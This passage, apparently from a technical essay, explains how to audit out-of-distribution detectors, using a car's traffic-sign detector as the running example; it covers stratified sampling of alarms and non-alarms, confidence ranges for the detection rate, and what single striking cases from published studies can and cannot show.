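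The reverse happens when a system discards withheld answers and people check only the ones it shows. Choe and Gangrade (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat the withheld answers as missing data and ask how well a classifier would score if it had to answer everything. If it abstains by a fixed rule, the visible answers can't determine that score, because the classifier could be arbitrarily bad on the inputs where it always abstains. If abstention is partly random, they can estimate the score, provided that the evaluation data are independent of the training data. A carmaker can solve the problem more easily by recording the withheld answers without displaying them, which leaves only the correct labels missing.

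### Auditing alarms and non-alarms

To get those labels without bias, the carmaker can have people label a random sample of alarms and another of non-alarms. The labellers should record the correct class before they learn what the detector and the classifier did. The carmaker can then use the labels to sort the sampled cases into the eight outcomes, including right answers withheld and wrong answers shown.

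An audit of detector A that sampled 200 alarms and 200 non-alarms would find about 122 unknown signs among the alarms and 7 among the non-alarms. Scaling these counts up to the full groups gives about 702 detections and 310 misses, an estimated detection rate of 69%. Pooling the 400 signs without scaling would give 122/129, or 95%, because the audit samples a much larger fraction of the alarms than of the non-alarms.

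The estimate is still rough. Seven misses in 200 are compatible with about 125 to 630 misses in the whole group, so the detection rate could be between 53% and 85%. Auditing 1,000 non-alarms would narrow this range to about 63–77%, so most of the labeling work should go into the non-alarms.

The problem gets worse when novel inputs are rare. On the road where 1% of signs are unknown, only 30 of detector A's 9,435 non-alarms are misses. A random sample of 200 non-alarms would contain none of these misses 53% of the time, and auditors would then estimate the detection rate at 100%. The title of the paper with the PSA example states the same difficulty for medical tests. Auditors can sample more heavily among non-alarms with high novelty scores if they weight each sign to correct for this. They must still sample some signs with low scores, because those include the unknown signs that the detector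 scores as thoroughly familiar.

### What a single case is good for

One case can refute a claim that something never happens. Zhang and Wischik recount that Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model of data density on CIFAR-10, and it gave pictures of house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10's own test pictures. That one pair of datasets disproved researchers' general expectation that such models would give unfamiliar pictures low densities, though it couldn't show how often such models make this error. A single miss doesn't refute a claim that a detector misses 1% of unknown signs.

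A strange case may also reveal an error in the test data. Bitterwolf and colleagues found images of known classes in OOD datasets used with ImageNet by inspecting the images one at a time. An efficient way to look for such errors is to start with the OOD inputs that the detector scores as most familiar, since some of them may belong to known classes.

Individual cases can suggest a type of failure for researchers to count. Li and colleagues begin with an imagined classifier for cars and trucks that confidently labels a dog a truck, because it never had to learn the features that distinguish dogs. They found the same failure in a real network trained on cats but not dogs, and larger tests on ImageNet pointed to a second cause. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given OOD dataset raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen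 for one dataset made detection worse on others. The larger tests confirmed that the failure is real, but the dog experiment alone could not show how common it is, because Li and colleagues chose dogs for their resemblance to cats.

Other striking examples hold up less well. Liu and colleagues illustrated the energy score with a photograph and an image of a house number that had nearly the same softmax score. In later tests by Xia and Bouganis, the energy score let through fewer OOD images than MSP on average, but more of those that resembled known ImageNet classes.

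The benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues comes closest to contradicting earlier positive results. Each of the three monitors it tested had performed best in the paper that introduced it, but across 79 datasets none was significantly better than the others. The poorly chosen thresholds may partly explain this.

Two results from that benchmark also show why a striking case needs checking. ALOOC's Matthews coefficient was high in heavy snow and negative in heavy fog, but ALOOC caught 71% of the altered signs in both tests. The coefficients differed because its false-alarm rate on unaltered signs was 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test. The weather in the altered pictures can't affect how a fixed detector treats an unaltered sign, so the cause was probably a difference in the set-up rather than the fog.

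A serious failure is worth investigating even if it doesn't show how often the detector fails. If a car displays a wrong speed limit and crashes, engineers can check whether the software found the sign, what novelty score the sign got and how far that score was from the threshold. A score just below the threshold suggests an ordinary miss of the kind expected from the detection rate. A very low score suggests that the network can't distinguish this kind of sign from a known one, which the engineers can test by collecting more signs of that kind.

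Lowering the threshold until the detector would have caught that one sign can cause many more false alarms. For example, if detector A's scores form two bell curves of equal width, raising its detection rate from 70% to 80% would increase its false alarms on 9,000 German signs from 450 to about 830.
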